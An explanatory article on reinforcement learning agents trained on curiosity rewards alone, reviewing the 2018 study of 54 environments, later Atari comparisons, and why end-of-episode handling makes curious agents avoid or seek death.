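# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Behave When Trained on Curiosity Alone

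## How an agent learns from curiosity alone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A designer usually supplies the reward, such as the score in a video game or a measure of how close a robot's arm is to the object it should reach. Curiosity-driven learning supplements or replaces that reward with one that the program computes itself. In the most common version, the program trains a model to predict what will happen next and receives a high reward when the prediction is wrong.

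Researchers have mostly used curiosity to supplement other rewards. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues from OpenAI, UC Berkeley and the University of Edinburgh trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 games and simulations. The training used neither scores nor any signal that a game had ended.

### Agents, rewards and returns

*Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning describes the basic setting as a loop between an agent and an environment. The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and selects an action, such as a joystick move. The environment changes and sends back the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns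 observations into actions. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network that gives a probability for each available action, and learning means adjusting that network. An episode is one run from start to finish, which in a game is usually from the first screen to game over.

The agent's objective is to maximize its total reward over time, the return, rather than the reward of the next step. The usual form of the return is a discounted sum:

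r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that "determines the present value of future rewards" (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). A reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37 when γ is 0.99, and by about 0.90 when γ is 0.999. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when there is no last step. This matters for curiosity-only agents because Burda and colleagues let the return continue past game over into the next game.

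Training relies mainly on two quantities, value and advantage. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps its current policy. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the policy's average expected return in the same situation. A learning algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

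The same learning algorithm can maximize extrinsic reward, intrinsic reward, or their sum. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment and is tied to a task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines intrinsic reward as reward that uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment.

The 2018 agents received only intrinsic reward. According to an OpenAI post about this work, a standard environment responds to each action with the next observation, a reward and an indicator of whether the episode is over. The 2018 study used only the observation, so scoring a point brought an agent intrinsic reward only if the game displayed the score and the change was hard to predict.

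### One round of training

Training alternates between playing and learning. During play, the policy network receives only the screen. Burda and colleagues converted each frame to grayscale, shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the four most recent frames, because a single frame doesn't show, for example, which way a ball is moving. In the Atari games and Super Mario Bros., each action lasted four frames. At step t, the agent receives observation xₜ and takes action aₜ, and the game then produces the next observation, xₜ₊₁.

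Two further networks turn that transition into a reward. The embedding network, φ, condenses an observation into 512 numbers, its features. The forward model, f, takes the current observation and the action and predicts the features of the next observation. The curiosity reward is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

With two features instead of 512, a prediction of (0.2, 0.7) and an outcome of (0.5, 0.3) would give a squared error of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. This formula is a special case of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the outcome. If the forward model's prediction represents a bell curve of fixed width centered on f(xₜ, aₜ), the surprisal equals the squared error times a constant, plus another constant, so both measures rank transitions in the same order.

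Burda and colleagues then trained the policy on the batch of play using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO makes several passes over each batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage. It clips the objective so that a large change to any action's probability in one update brings no extra benefit. Burda and colleagues chose PPO because it needed little tuning from one environment to the next.

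The forward model trains on the same transitions, which reduces the prediction errors that the policy is rewarded for finding. The policy leads the agent to places where predictions fail, and the data it gathers there improve the predictions. The next round then begins with a slightly different policy and reward.

### A reward that wears off

Rewarding an agent for the forward model's prediction error pushes it toward new screens. Suppose a game starts with a choice between a door on the left that always opens in the same way and a corridor on the right that leads, each time, to a screen the forward model has never trained on. In the first round the door is also new, so the model's error is 1 for both options. After that, the error on the door halves every round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, while a new screen still earns the agent a reward of 1.

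Suppose also that the policy picks the door 80% of the time. In the first round the average reward is 1 and neither option has an advantage. In the second the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, which gives the door an advantage of −0.1 and the corridor +0.4. If the policy were still the same in the third round, the average would be 0.4 and the advantages −0.15 and +0.6. PPO therefore shifts probability to the corridor, although nothing in the game has changed. This can happen even when the new screen is far away. With γ at 0.99, a new screen 100 steps away has a discounted value of 0.37, which is less than the door's reward of 0.5 in the second round but more than its 0.25 in the third. The corridor keeps its advantage only as long as it leads to new screens.

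Real prediction errors fall less evenly than this, and they stay high for longer in situations with complicated dynamics, but they still fall. This makes the curiosity reward awkward to maximize. Unlike a point in a game, which is worth the same throughout training, the curiosity reward for a given event shrinks because, as Burda and colleagues put it, "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time." This drift is inherent in the method. If the embedding network is also learning, the prediction targets move too, which adds a second drift. Either way, the agent's value estimates are based on earlier rewards and go out of date while it is using them.

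Several of the study's practical choices were meant to contain this. Prediction errors can vary widely between games and can shrink over the course of a run, so no single set of training parameters would suit them all. Burda and colleagues' most important choice was therefore to divide each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards. This keeps rewards in a range where the agent can learn value estimates quickly. It doesn't change the ranking of events within a round, so the corridor in the example still ranks above the door. The team also rescaled the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and rescaled the observations using statistics from 10,000 steps of random play.

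The other choice was to run many copies of the same game at once. The standard number was 128, each contributing 128 steps per round, for a batch of 16,384 transitions. Burda and colleagues report that more copies made training much more stable. This is probably in large part because 128 consecutive steps of a single game look much alike, and an update from them alone would bias both the policy and the forward model toward whatever was on the screen at that moment. Simulator limits held the team to 32 copies of its 3D mazes and simulated robots, but it ran 2,048 for one large Mario experiment. By default, their released code trains a curiosity-only agent on the Atari game Breakout with 128 copies, or 1,024 on a machine with eight graphics processors.

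### What the model has to predict

The simplest forward model would predict the next screen pixel by pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) argued against this in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, using the example of tree leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error never goes away, and an agent could keep collecting reward for leaves that don't affect it. Researchers call such an endless source of error a noisy TV. Predicting features instead of pixels can leave out some of the irrelevant detail.

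Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact, kept all the important information and stayed stable during training, but none of the methods they considered was certain to provide all three. Random features come from an embedding network with fixed random weights, so they are perfectly stable, but they may miss important information. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations, so they tend to represent what the agent can control. They may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, and they shift as the network learns. The study also tried raw pixels and the features of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short summary.

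*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND) later the same year. RND is easy to confuse with a forward model that uses random features, since both include an untrained network. A forward model takes the current observation and an action and predicts features of the *next* observation. In RND, a second network takes an observation and learns to predict the random network's output on that *same* observation, without using the action or predicting the future. The reward is again a squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², where x is the observation, f is the fixed random network and f̂ is the network being trained. Because the observation fully determines the correct output, chance events in the game do not make that output random.

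The RND paper uses images of handwritten digits to test whether failing to imitate a random network indicates novelty. The researchers trained the imitating network on zeros, which stood in for familiar situations, and a smaller number of some other digit, which stood in for rare ones. The more examples of the other digit they included, the lower the network's error on new images of it. The experiment also counters the objection that a good enough optimizer would learn to copy the random network on every possible input, after which nothing would count as new. That could happen in principle, but ordinary gradient-based training did not generalize that far. The result also applies loosely to forward models, which rely on the same tendency of neural networks to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data.

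### From 1990 to 2018

The principle is much older than Burda and colleagues' networks. In a later review, Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first version to 1990. It used a recurrent neural network as a model of the world, and the reward was proportional to the model's prediction errors. Belikov credits him with the first formal computational methods for artificial curiosity. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) restates the scheme in terms that also fit the 2018 training loop. The controller receives reinforcement whenever the model's prediction differs from reality. Since the model adapts, the reinforcement for any given situation shrinks, and the controller gets "bored" and turns to parts of the environment it cannot yet predict.

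The 1991 paper already criticized that scheme. In an environment with real randomness, the errors never dwindle, so Schmidhuber proposed rewarding *improvement* in the model's predictions instead of the errors themselves. He reported a test in an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly deterministic, where the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

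Pathak and colleagues, 26 years later, wanted curiosity to work on images. They thought learning progress was a sound idea, but nobody knew how to compute it efficiently. They therefore returned to plain prediction error, using inverse-dynamics features to filter out whatever was irrelevant to the agent. Much of their paper uses curiosity in its usual role, as a supplement when extrinsic reward is rare. In one 3D maze built on the game Doom, even a perfect player needed 350 steps to reach the only reward. Agents without curiosity never learned to reach it, while agents with curiosity achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs.

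Pathak and colleagues had also trained agents with no extrinsic reward before the 2018 study did. Their maze agent learned to follow corridors from room to room, whereas an agent acting at random often got stuck against a wall. Their Mario agent crossed more than 30% of the first level. In related work, researchers who rewarded agents for visiting rarely seen states had reported substantial exploration of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge without using its score, and some researchers in evolutionary computing had for years selected programs for novelty alone.

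Experiments in Mario and one maze could not show whether agents make progress without a score in general or only in those two environments. Burda and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there had been "no systematic study of learning with only intrinsic rewards." Their study covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a version of Pong with a curious agent on both sides, and two 3D mazes. It also removed the end-of-episode signal, which can reveal a lot about the task and which earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had left in place. The researchers recorded game scores only to evaluate the agents. Any points the agents earned were a by-product of looking for things that the forward model could not yet predict. The researchers also published videos of all 54 environments, which are useful because a score captures only part of what an agent does when it isn't trained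 to score.

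## What the 2018 study of 54 environments found

Burda and colleagues studied what an agent does when curiosity is its only reward, and how much its behavior depends on the features its forward model has to predict. They first trained agents on nine games, eight from Atari plus Super Mario Bros., using four prediction targets for each: raw pixels, random features, inverse-dynamics features and the features of a variational autoencoder. They then tested random and inverse-dynamics features on all 48 Atari games. Most of their curves average three runs with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the chance events during training.

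Scores rose during training in most of the nine games and were sometimes comparable to those of agents rewarded for their score. Pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. The autoencoder's features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and made training somewhat unstable. Random features did surprisingly well, which the researchers attribute to the stability of these features and the simplicity of Atari screens, which lets random features keep most of the important information.

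The other environments required different measures. In two-player Pong, curious agents controlled both paddles, so one agent lost every point the other won, and the researchers measured how long the games lasted. They counted ball bounces in one simulated-robot task and relied on video in the other. In the mazes, the runs they plotted included a reward for reaching the last room, so those results are about curiosity as a supplement to another reward.

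### Better than a random player

The headline result for the 48 Atari games is a comparison with a player that presses buttons at random. In the main text, Burda and colleagues report that agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than the random player in 75% of the games, and agents with random features in 70%. In the appendix, they report that the agents did so for most of training in about 71% and 67% of the games. Each figure differs by about two games, probably because a few agents beat the random player during only part of training. The appendix figures are safer to quote because they come with a criterion. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference, Burda and colleagues give no percentages and write only of "surprisingly good performance" and a high degree of alignment between curiosity and many games' scores.

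Even the lowest of these figures is hard to attribute to luck. If each game were a coin flip, 32 or more wins out of 48 would happen about 1.5% of the time. The study's evidence that inverse-dynamics features work better than random ones is much weaker. They did better in 55% of the games, a lead that coin flips would produce about one time in three.

Beating a random player is a low standard, though. *Atari-5* (2022), a paper that looks for five games that can represent the standard set of 57, lists the average scores of a random player and a human for each game. In Seaquest, the random player gets 68 points and the human about 42,000. An agent that scored 100 would beat the random player but cover less than 0.1% of the distance between the two. In Venture and Montezuma's Revenge, the random player scores nothing, so an agent that scores any points beats it.

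An agent can also beat a random player without exploring well. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The random player moves back and forth and averages 0.01 crossings per game, against 29.6 for the human. A policy that only held the joystick up would easily beat the random player without having learned anything about traffic. Almost any kind of training could make a policy more consistent, and consistency raises the score in a game like this. To tell whether the curiosity reward itself helped, we would want to compare these agents with agents trained in the same way on a meaningless reward. The pixel agents are the closest to such a control. They used the same learning algorithm and also maximized a prediction error, but they did badly in all nine games. This suggests that the choice of what to predict matters, at least in those games.

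*Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) raises a different problem. If a game's score were reversed so that points counted against the player, an agent trained only on intrinsic reward would behave exactly the same but would probably do worse than a random one. Whether the agent beats a random player therefore depends on how well its habits happen to fit the scoring rules, as well as on how much it has learned.

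### The average game, the best game and the longest game

The main curves show the mean return, the agents' average score at a given stage of training. To better measure exploration, Burda and colleagues also plotted the best return and average episode length for the eight Atari games and Mario.

The mean can understate how far a curious agent gets. Since the curiosity reward wears off, the agent has no reason to keep going back to a distant room, even one full of points. Suppose one agent scores 400 in one game out of ten and nothing in the others, while another scores 40 every time. Both have a mean of 40, but the first has found a part of the game that the second never reached. Best return shows this difference but is much more sensitive to luck. With 128 copies playing at once, there are many chances for one lucky high score, so a fair comparison would use the random player's best game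 rather than its average.

Episode length mostly measures survival. In Breakout, agents that survive longer also score more. In Pong, the games kept getting longer after the scores leveled off, because the agents were prolonging rallies instead of winning points. These agents were therefore still learning when their scores were flat, though the longer games could be mistaken for progress at winning.

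Averaging over three seeds can also hide large differences between runs. In a side experiment, the researchers added a small curiosity reward to the score in five Atari games where points are rare. In Venture, agents with the combined reward averaged 416 points, with a standard error of 416. Because scores cannot be negative, this means one run averaged about 1,248 points and the other two scored zero. Some of the curiosity-only averages could also come from a single successful run, and three runs are too few to show how often such a success would recur.

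### Atlantis and Ice Hockey

According to OpenAI's summary, the agents' competence ranged from seemingly random actions to deliberate interaction with the environment. Burda and colleagues note that the agents did worse than chance in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and that in some environments the agents' behavior even seemed to "minimize the return, rather than maximize it."

An agent can score far above chance in both games. *Agent57* (2020) describes an agent from the AI company DeepMind that learns from the game score plus a bonus for novelty. The agent averaged about 1.5 million points in Atlantis, where a random player gets 12,850 and a human about 29,000. In Ice Hockey it averaged 64, compared with −11 for the random player and 1 for the human.

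An agent that never receives the score can still unintentionally learn habits that lower it. The score in Ice Hockey is goals scored minus goals conceded, but the agent is rewarded for its forward model's prediction error, regardless of whether an event helps or hurts the score. If the moments after conceding a goal were harder to predict than ordinary play, the agent would learn to concede. In Atlantis, where the player fires guns at ships attacking a city, a random player gets its points by shooting constantly. An agent that found something more interesting to do than shoot would score lower than the random player. These explanations are guesses, and the score curves alone can't confirm them.

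Burda and colleagues offer two general explanations for the failures. Either the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or the agent explores inefficiently. Better exploration, through more stable training or better features, should raise the score only in the second case. The researchers did find inefficient exploration in Super Mario Bros., where agents trained with 2,048 copies of the game got much further than agents trained with 128. They ran no such test on Atlantis or Ice Hockey, so the 2018 results don't show which explanation applies to those games.

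### Juggling and walking

The two robot tasks came from Roboschool, a set of physics simulations whose objects are harder to control than those in Atari games. For the juggling task, the researchers took Roboschool's version of Pong, removed one paddle and added a second ball. They divided each of the paddle's two dimensions of movement into five settings, which gave the agent 25 possible actions. The agent received only pixels, although the simulator could have supplied the exact positions and speeds of the balls.

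The agent learned to intercept the balls and strike them when they came within its area. Burda and colleagues tracked this by counting bounces. This measure suits a curiosity-only agent because it records how much the agent interacts with the balls without presupposing a goal. It is a weaker measure of skill, because an agent could get a high count either by juggling with control or by swatting at everything nearby.

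The other robot, called the Ant, has eight controllable joints and stands on a track. Its standard task rewards distance along the track, which is a poor measure of a curious agent because the agent could walk well while going sideways or in circles. The researchers therefore judged the Ant's movement from video, and they report that "a walking like behavior" emerged from curiosity alone.

This is the least well-supported result in the study. People readily see purpose in a moving body, and the researchers report no measurement that would distinguish walking from thrashing. A measure that ignores direction would have helped, such as the total distance covered compared with that of an Ant moving at random. Walking is still a plausible outcome, because moving keeps changing the Ant's surroundings, which soon become easy to predict if it lies still.

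### Later Atari agents without a score

Other teams have since trained agents without score rewards on some of the same Atari games. Song and colleagues used 18 games and masked the on-screen score so that no agent could react to it. They were testing their own reward, which an agent earns by gaining control over objects in the game, and ran the 2018 curiosity method for comparison. Training lasted 80 million steps, and the reported scores are averages over the last 50 games played.

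*Atari-5* lists a score for random play in 17 of these games, and the curiosity agents beat it in 13 of them, or 76%. That is close to the shares Burda and colleagues reported, even though these agents couldn't see the score, so a changing number on the screen can't be the main reason curious agents score points. Song and colleagues also gave every agent a map of the parts of the screen it probably controlled, so this isn't an exact replication.

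A score can be better than random and still be far below a human's. In the median game, the curiosity agents' score was about 10% of the way from the random player's score to the human's. They outscored the human in only two games, Breakout and James Bond.

Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, also used 18 Atari games. Their agent earns reward for prediction error too, but it predicts with a different kind of network, built from eight small modules. Only four modules are active at each step, two to represent the current screen and two to predict the next one. They trained with PPO on 128 copies of each game, mostly for 170 million steps, but stopped some runs at 50 million. They then had each trained agent play ten times with new seeds and averaged the scores.

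The 2018 agents received no end-of-episode signal, but Santana and colleagues ended the episode when the player died. They also capped episodes at 4,500 steps to keep the learned policy from collapsing.

Their agent scored higher than their own re-run of the 2018 method in 16 of the 18 games, all except Solaris and Gravitar. In Freeway it averaged 3.2 crossings and sometimes made seven, while the re-run averaged 1.0 and never made more than three. The new agent also beat the random scores in *Atari-5* in every game except Pitfall. The margins were again small by human standards. In the median game its score was about 8% of the way from the random player's to the human's, and it beat the human only in Atlantis.

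The re-run of the 2018 method beat the random player in 9 of the 18 games, a much lower share than Burda and colleagues or Song and colleagues found. The two later studies share eight games, so their results can be compared directly.

| Game | Random player | Human | 2018 method, run by Song and colleagues | 2018 method, run by Santana and colleagues | New agent of Santana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
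| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 1,003 | 110 | 2,465 |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,188 | 4,625 | 1,900 | 6,300 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 864 | 348 | 988 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 3,262 | 1,621 | 6,128 |
| James Bond | 29 | 303 | 603 | 35 | 245 |
| Kung Fu Master | 259 | 22,736 | 3,042 | 80 | 510 |
| Robotank | 2.2 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 422 | 88 | 402 |

Song and colleagues used nominally the same method as Santana and colleagues' re-run but scored higher in all eight games, and 38 times as high in Kung Fu Master. Santana and colleagues' new agent beats their re-run in every game but beats Song and colleagues' run in only five, so part of its apparent advantage comes from a weak baseline. One possible cause of the gap between the two runs is how the teams scaled the screen images. Santana and colleagues found that the 2018 study's scaling method typically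 made the policy collapse after 50 million steps, and they replaced it with a simpler one. The map of controllable areas may also have helped Song and colleagues' agents. A curiosity-only agent can score above or below the random player because of details unrelated to curiosity.

The newer study adds most on Atlantis. Its re-run of the 2018 method scored 9,800, below the random player's 12,850, which agrees with Burda and colleagues' result. The new agent scored 47,540. Its reward was also a prediction error and it never received the score, so novelty and points in Atlantis must be related. This favors inefficient exploration as the explanation for the 2018 failure. An end-of-episode signal can make survival more valuable, but it is unlikely to explain the new agent's success, because Santana and colleagues report treating death as the end of the game in all their experiments, including the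 re-run that failed. They did not test Ice Hockey.

The choice of what an agent predicts can matter as much as its method of prediction. In *Noisy Agents*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained agents to predict sounds. Their system groups a game's sounds into categories, such as explosions, and rewards the agent when it fails to predict which category comes next. Without any score reward, it did significantly better than several image-based curiosity methods in 15 of 20 Atari games and about as well in the other five. It did less well in games such as Freeway and Time Pilot, where background music or noise doesn't correspond to any event. The researchers used three seeds per game, but only 8 parallel copies and 10 million steps. Using so few copies may have hurt the image-based methods by making their training less stable.

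### Beyond Atari

In more complicated worlds, the exploring agent's score is less informative, so researchers have recently tested whether its experience is useful for something else. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards within a single system. Each agent explored on intrinsic reward alone while the system learned a world model, a network that simulates the results of the agent's actions. The researchers then trained a separate policy for the actual task inside that simulation and tested it in the real environment.

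One of their environments was Craftax Classic, an open-ended game in which the player gathers resources and crafts tools. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best method reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task from the start. Plain prediction error, the simplest form of curiosity in the comparison, also performed strongly. Many methods based on visiting rare states or learning distinguishable skills were no better than random exploration there, although they had beaten it in simulated-body tasks. The result supports the 2018 choice of a simple reward, but it measures how useful the agent's experience was to another policy, not how well the curious agent itself played.

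In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) accept that curiosity can replace the score in simpler environments such as Atari, but they write that Game Boy games, including Pokémon and Zelda titles, are too complex to clear on curiosity alone. They rewarded agents for reaching screens unlike any they had already seen in the episode. The agents often settled on a single route to one striking event, such as entering a new map. To get more variety, the researchers trained several generations of agents in sequence and rewarded each only for screens that the earlier ones had missed.

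This revealed many game-specific mechanics, including some that an AI model playing the games did not know about or could not use consistently. The researchers then had a model that can read images and text watch the most novel stretches of play and write guides from them. With the guides, the share of short tasks that the playing model completed rose by 22% in some games and fell by 30% in the worst case.

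## Why curious agents avoid dying

Many of the 2018 agents learned to stay alive, although the researchers set no penalty for dying and hid the signal that a game had ended. Burda and colleagues attribute this to boredom. When a game ends, the agent returns to the opening screens, which its forward model already predicts well, so it earns little reward there. This explanation is plausible, but survival is weak evidence for it, because the way a learning algorithm handles the end of a game can make almost any positive reward teach an agent to survive.

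### How an end-of-episode signal leaks the task

When the end-of-episode flag, usually called "done", appears, the learning algorithm counts all later rewards as zero. Suppose an agent's only reward is +1 at every step, regardless of what is on the screen. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, surviving another 100 steps is worth about 63 and surviving another 500 is worth about 99, so the agent learns to keep the game going. In Breakout, it does this by hitting the ball back, which also breaks bricks and scores points. Burda and colleagues report that +1 per step alive is enough for a high score there.

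A negative reward has the opposite effect. At −1 per step, an agent that dies at once loses 1 and an agent that plays forever loses 100, so the agent learns to die as quickly as possible. Curiosity rewards are squared errors and can't be negative, so with the flag in place they always include a bonus for survival, regardless of what the forward model predicts poorly.

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert, ran into the same problem. In a common design, a second network scores how closely each move resembles the expert's, and the agent's reward depends on that score. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one popular version of this reward is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode whatever score its moves get. This made it hard to tell whether a successful agent had learned from the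 expert or only from receiving a positive reward at every step. They solved this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of leaving it at zero.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and work out how strong survival bias can be. Suppose the agent gets a reward of R for each move that matches the expert's and 0 for any other, and the expert's last move completes the task and ends the episode. The agent can put off that move forever by alternating between a wrong move and a right one. It gives up R now but gets R on every second step, starting with the next one, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ²) times R, where γ is the discount factor. Stalling is better than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62, and at γ = 0.99 it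 is worth almost 50 times as much.

Their tests in small grid worlds showed the reverse of the Breakout result. In one condition, the agent got the same negative reward at every step and no information from the expert. It still learned to reach the goal in the simpler worlds, where only reaching the goal ended the episode. In worlds where other things also ended the episode, such as lava or a wrong door, agents with negative rewards learned worse policies.

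### Letting the return continue past game over

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode flag, a small change in code. PPO adds up the rewards from each 128-step round of play and uses the agent's value estimate for everything after that. The flag sets the value after a death to zero. Without it, the algorithm uses the estimated value of the next observation, which is the first screen of a new game. Death becomes one more transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring." A constant reward of +1 per step no longer affects what the agent learns, because the return is 100 whatever it does.

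An invented example shows how much the flag matters. An agent with γ at 0.99 has reached the frontier of what it knows, where prediction errors earn it 1 per step. If it dies, it must replay 50 familiar steps at 0.1 each to get back. Staying at the frontier is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A restart is worth

0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 ≈ 3.9 + 60.5 ≈ 64.

The agent should therefore die on purpose only if the death itself brings a reward of more than about 36, which is the return it loses by going back to the familiar opening screens. If the flag ended the return at death, the agent would lose another 64, so the death would have to bring a reward of more than 100.

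The difference grows as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. With γ at 0.999, the threshold rises to 1,000 if the return ends at death, but only to about 44 if it continues. If the return continues, the threshold can't exceed 45 at any discount factor, because that is the total the agent loses, before discounting, by earning 0.1 instead of 1 for 50 steps.

The threshold also falls as the frontier becomes familiar. If the reward there drops to 0.4 per step, the agent loses only about 12 in reward by dying. If it drops below 0.1, perhaps because the agent is stuck in a dead end that it now predicts better than the opening screens, the agent gains reward by dying. The agent should also have little reason to avoid dying early in training, when the start of the game is still new.

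The boredom explanation also requires familiarity to carry over from one game to the next. It does in *Large-Scale Study*, because the forward model keeps its training, but some later methods partly erase it between episodes. In *Never Give Up* (2020), one part of the novelty reward depends on a memory that starts each episode empty. By that measure the opening screens are new again after every death, although a second, lifelong measure of novelty scales the reward. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) warns that if novelty is always reset at the end of an episode, the initial states will always get a higher reward. An agent whose novelty reward resets this way would have less reason to avoid dying.

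Game scores are a poor fit for a return that continues past game over, because points don't lose value when the agent earns them again. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues note that an agent could find some points near the start, deliberately get a game over, and repeat this forever. When they combined curiosity with the score, they therefore estimated the two returns separately and added the estimates. The curiosity return continued past game over, while the score return stopped there. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes a bug in the team's code that zeroed an array and let the score return continue into the next game. The team noticed only because the value estimates for the score looked suspiciously periodic.

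### Montezuma's Revenge without the score

Ending the return at death can also discourage exploration. Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, a player attempting a tricky maneuver to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably die, but if she succeeds, her curiosity will be well rewarded. If her return ended at death, she would lose all future reward by failing and might become too cautious. In practice, dying only means replaying the beginning, which she now finds less interesting.

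If the maneuver works one time in five, Alice should attempt it when the secret room adds more than four times the return she would lose by dying. With the numbers from the earlier example, that threshold is about 142 if her return continues after death and 400 if it doesn't. A room worth an extra 200 would therefore attract her only if her return continues after death.

Pathak and colleagues had a similar problem in 2017. Their curiosity-only Mario agent got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the first level, which it could cross only with a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. When it fell in, it died and received no further reward, so it never found out that there was something to explore on the other side. The 2018 Mario agent got through several levels, but it also used a different learning algorithm and trained 100 times as long, so its success can't be attributed to the continuing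 return.

The RND paper makes a more direct comparison in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles, collects keys and opens doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND reward alone. For some agents the return ended at game over, and for others it continued past that point. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, a method called sticky actions, so that agents couldn't succeed by memorizing a fixed sequence. Burda and colleagues measured the average score per game and the number of rooms the agents found during training.

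The agents with the continuing return did better on both measures. They found more rooms with γ at 0.999 than at 0.99, and one run found 21. In four of the five runs at 0.999, the best return was 6,700 points. The best earlier result the paper cites for an agent without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state was 15 rooms and 6,600 points, and that agent, unlike the curious ones, received the score. An average human gets 4,753 points, although that isn't directly comparable to an agent's best game. The curious agents' average scores were not consistently high, since the reward for collecting a key fades.

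This is good evidence that ending the return at death limited exploration. It is weaker evidence for the Alice explanation, since the researchers don't report whether the agents with the continuing return took more risks or died more often. The benefit of looking further ahead is also uncertain, because the researchers write later in the paper that the higher discount factor made no significant difference in this experiment and hurt performance when they added the score.

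Among agents that received both rewards, the continuing curiosity return again led to more rooms, though the gap was smaller than with curiosity alone. The average score was about the same. One proposed explanation is that the score helps preserve useful behaviors that the agent would otherwise drop.

### When danger and death are interesting

When the return continues past death, dying can lower it only through what happens afterward. The moment of death can itself be rewarding. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND reward over one long game of Montezuma's Revenge and labeled spikes with the events on screen. Eight of these spikes came during narrow escapes from an enemy, and four came when the agent lost a life.

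The reward at that instant is the same whether the agent escapes an enemy or is too slow. The difference is in future reward, which falls less when the agent loses one of several lives than when the game ends. An agent could therefore lose lives for their novelty while still avoiding the end of the game. The plot doesn't show whether any agent did this, and deaths should become less surprising as they accumulate.

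Once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, a behavior the researchers call "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another Atari game. The researchers suggest that the agent rarely experiences such situations because they are hard to reach, so the network being trained still makes large errors on them.

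These agents also received the game score, and the return from the score did end at death. They had probably learned to get past skulls partly for points, so the dance can't be attributed to curiosity alone. By the time it began, though, the agents' own estimates showed few more points within reach, so curiosity is the more likely reason they stayed near the skull. They avoided death but sought out places where it was likely, which an agent that simply avoided danger would not have done.

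Novelty-seeking agents don't avoid a fall when it offers enough variety. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of agent to control a simulated humanoid that starts at the edge of a cliff, sliding toward the drop at 1 meter per second. For comparison, they included two novelty-seeking methods, RND and the 2017 curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues. Agents trained with either method learned to jump off the cliff. They also jumped off a narrow pedestal and rolled around on a treadmill.

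Falling earns more reward than the threshold in the invented example. A body that drops 5 meters is in the air for about a second, or 30 steps at the simulation's control rate, and can pass through many unfamiliar poses. Avoiding a fall is also worth less than avoiding death in an Atari game, because a humanoid that can't yet balance will probably fall soon whatever it does, so it has little future reward to lose.

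In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated OP3, a small humanoid robot with 20 controllable joints, on curiosity alone for 100,000 episodes. It learned to keep its balance over roughly the first 2,000. An episode normally lasted 200 steps, or 10 seconds, but ended early if the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. The reward at each step was a prediction error mapped to the range from 0 to 1, so it was never negative.

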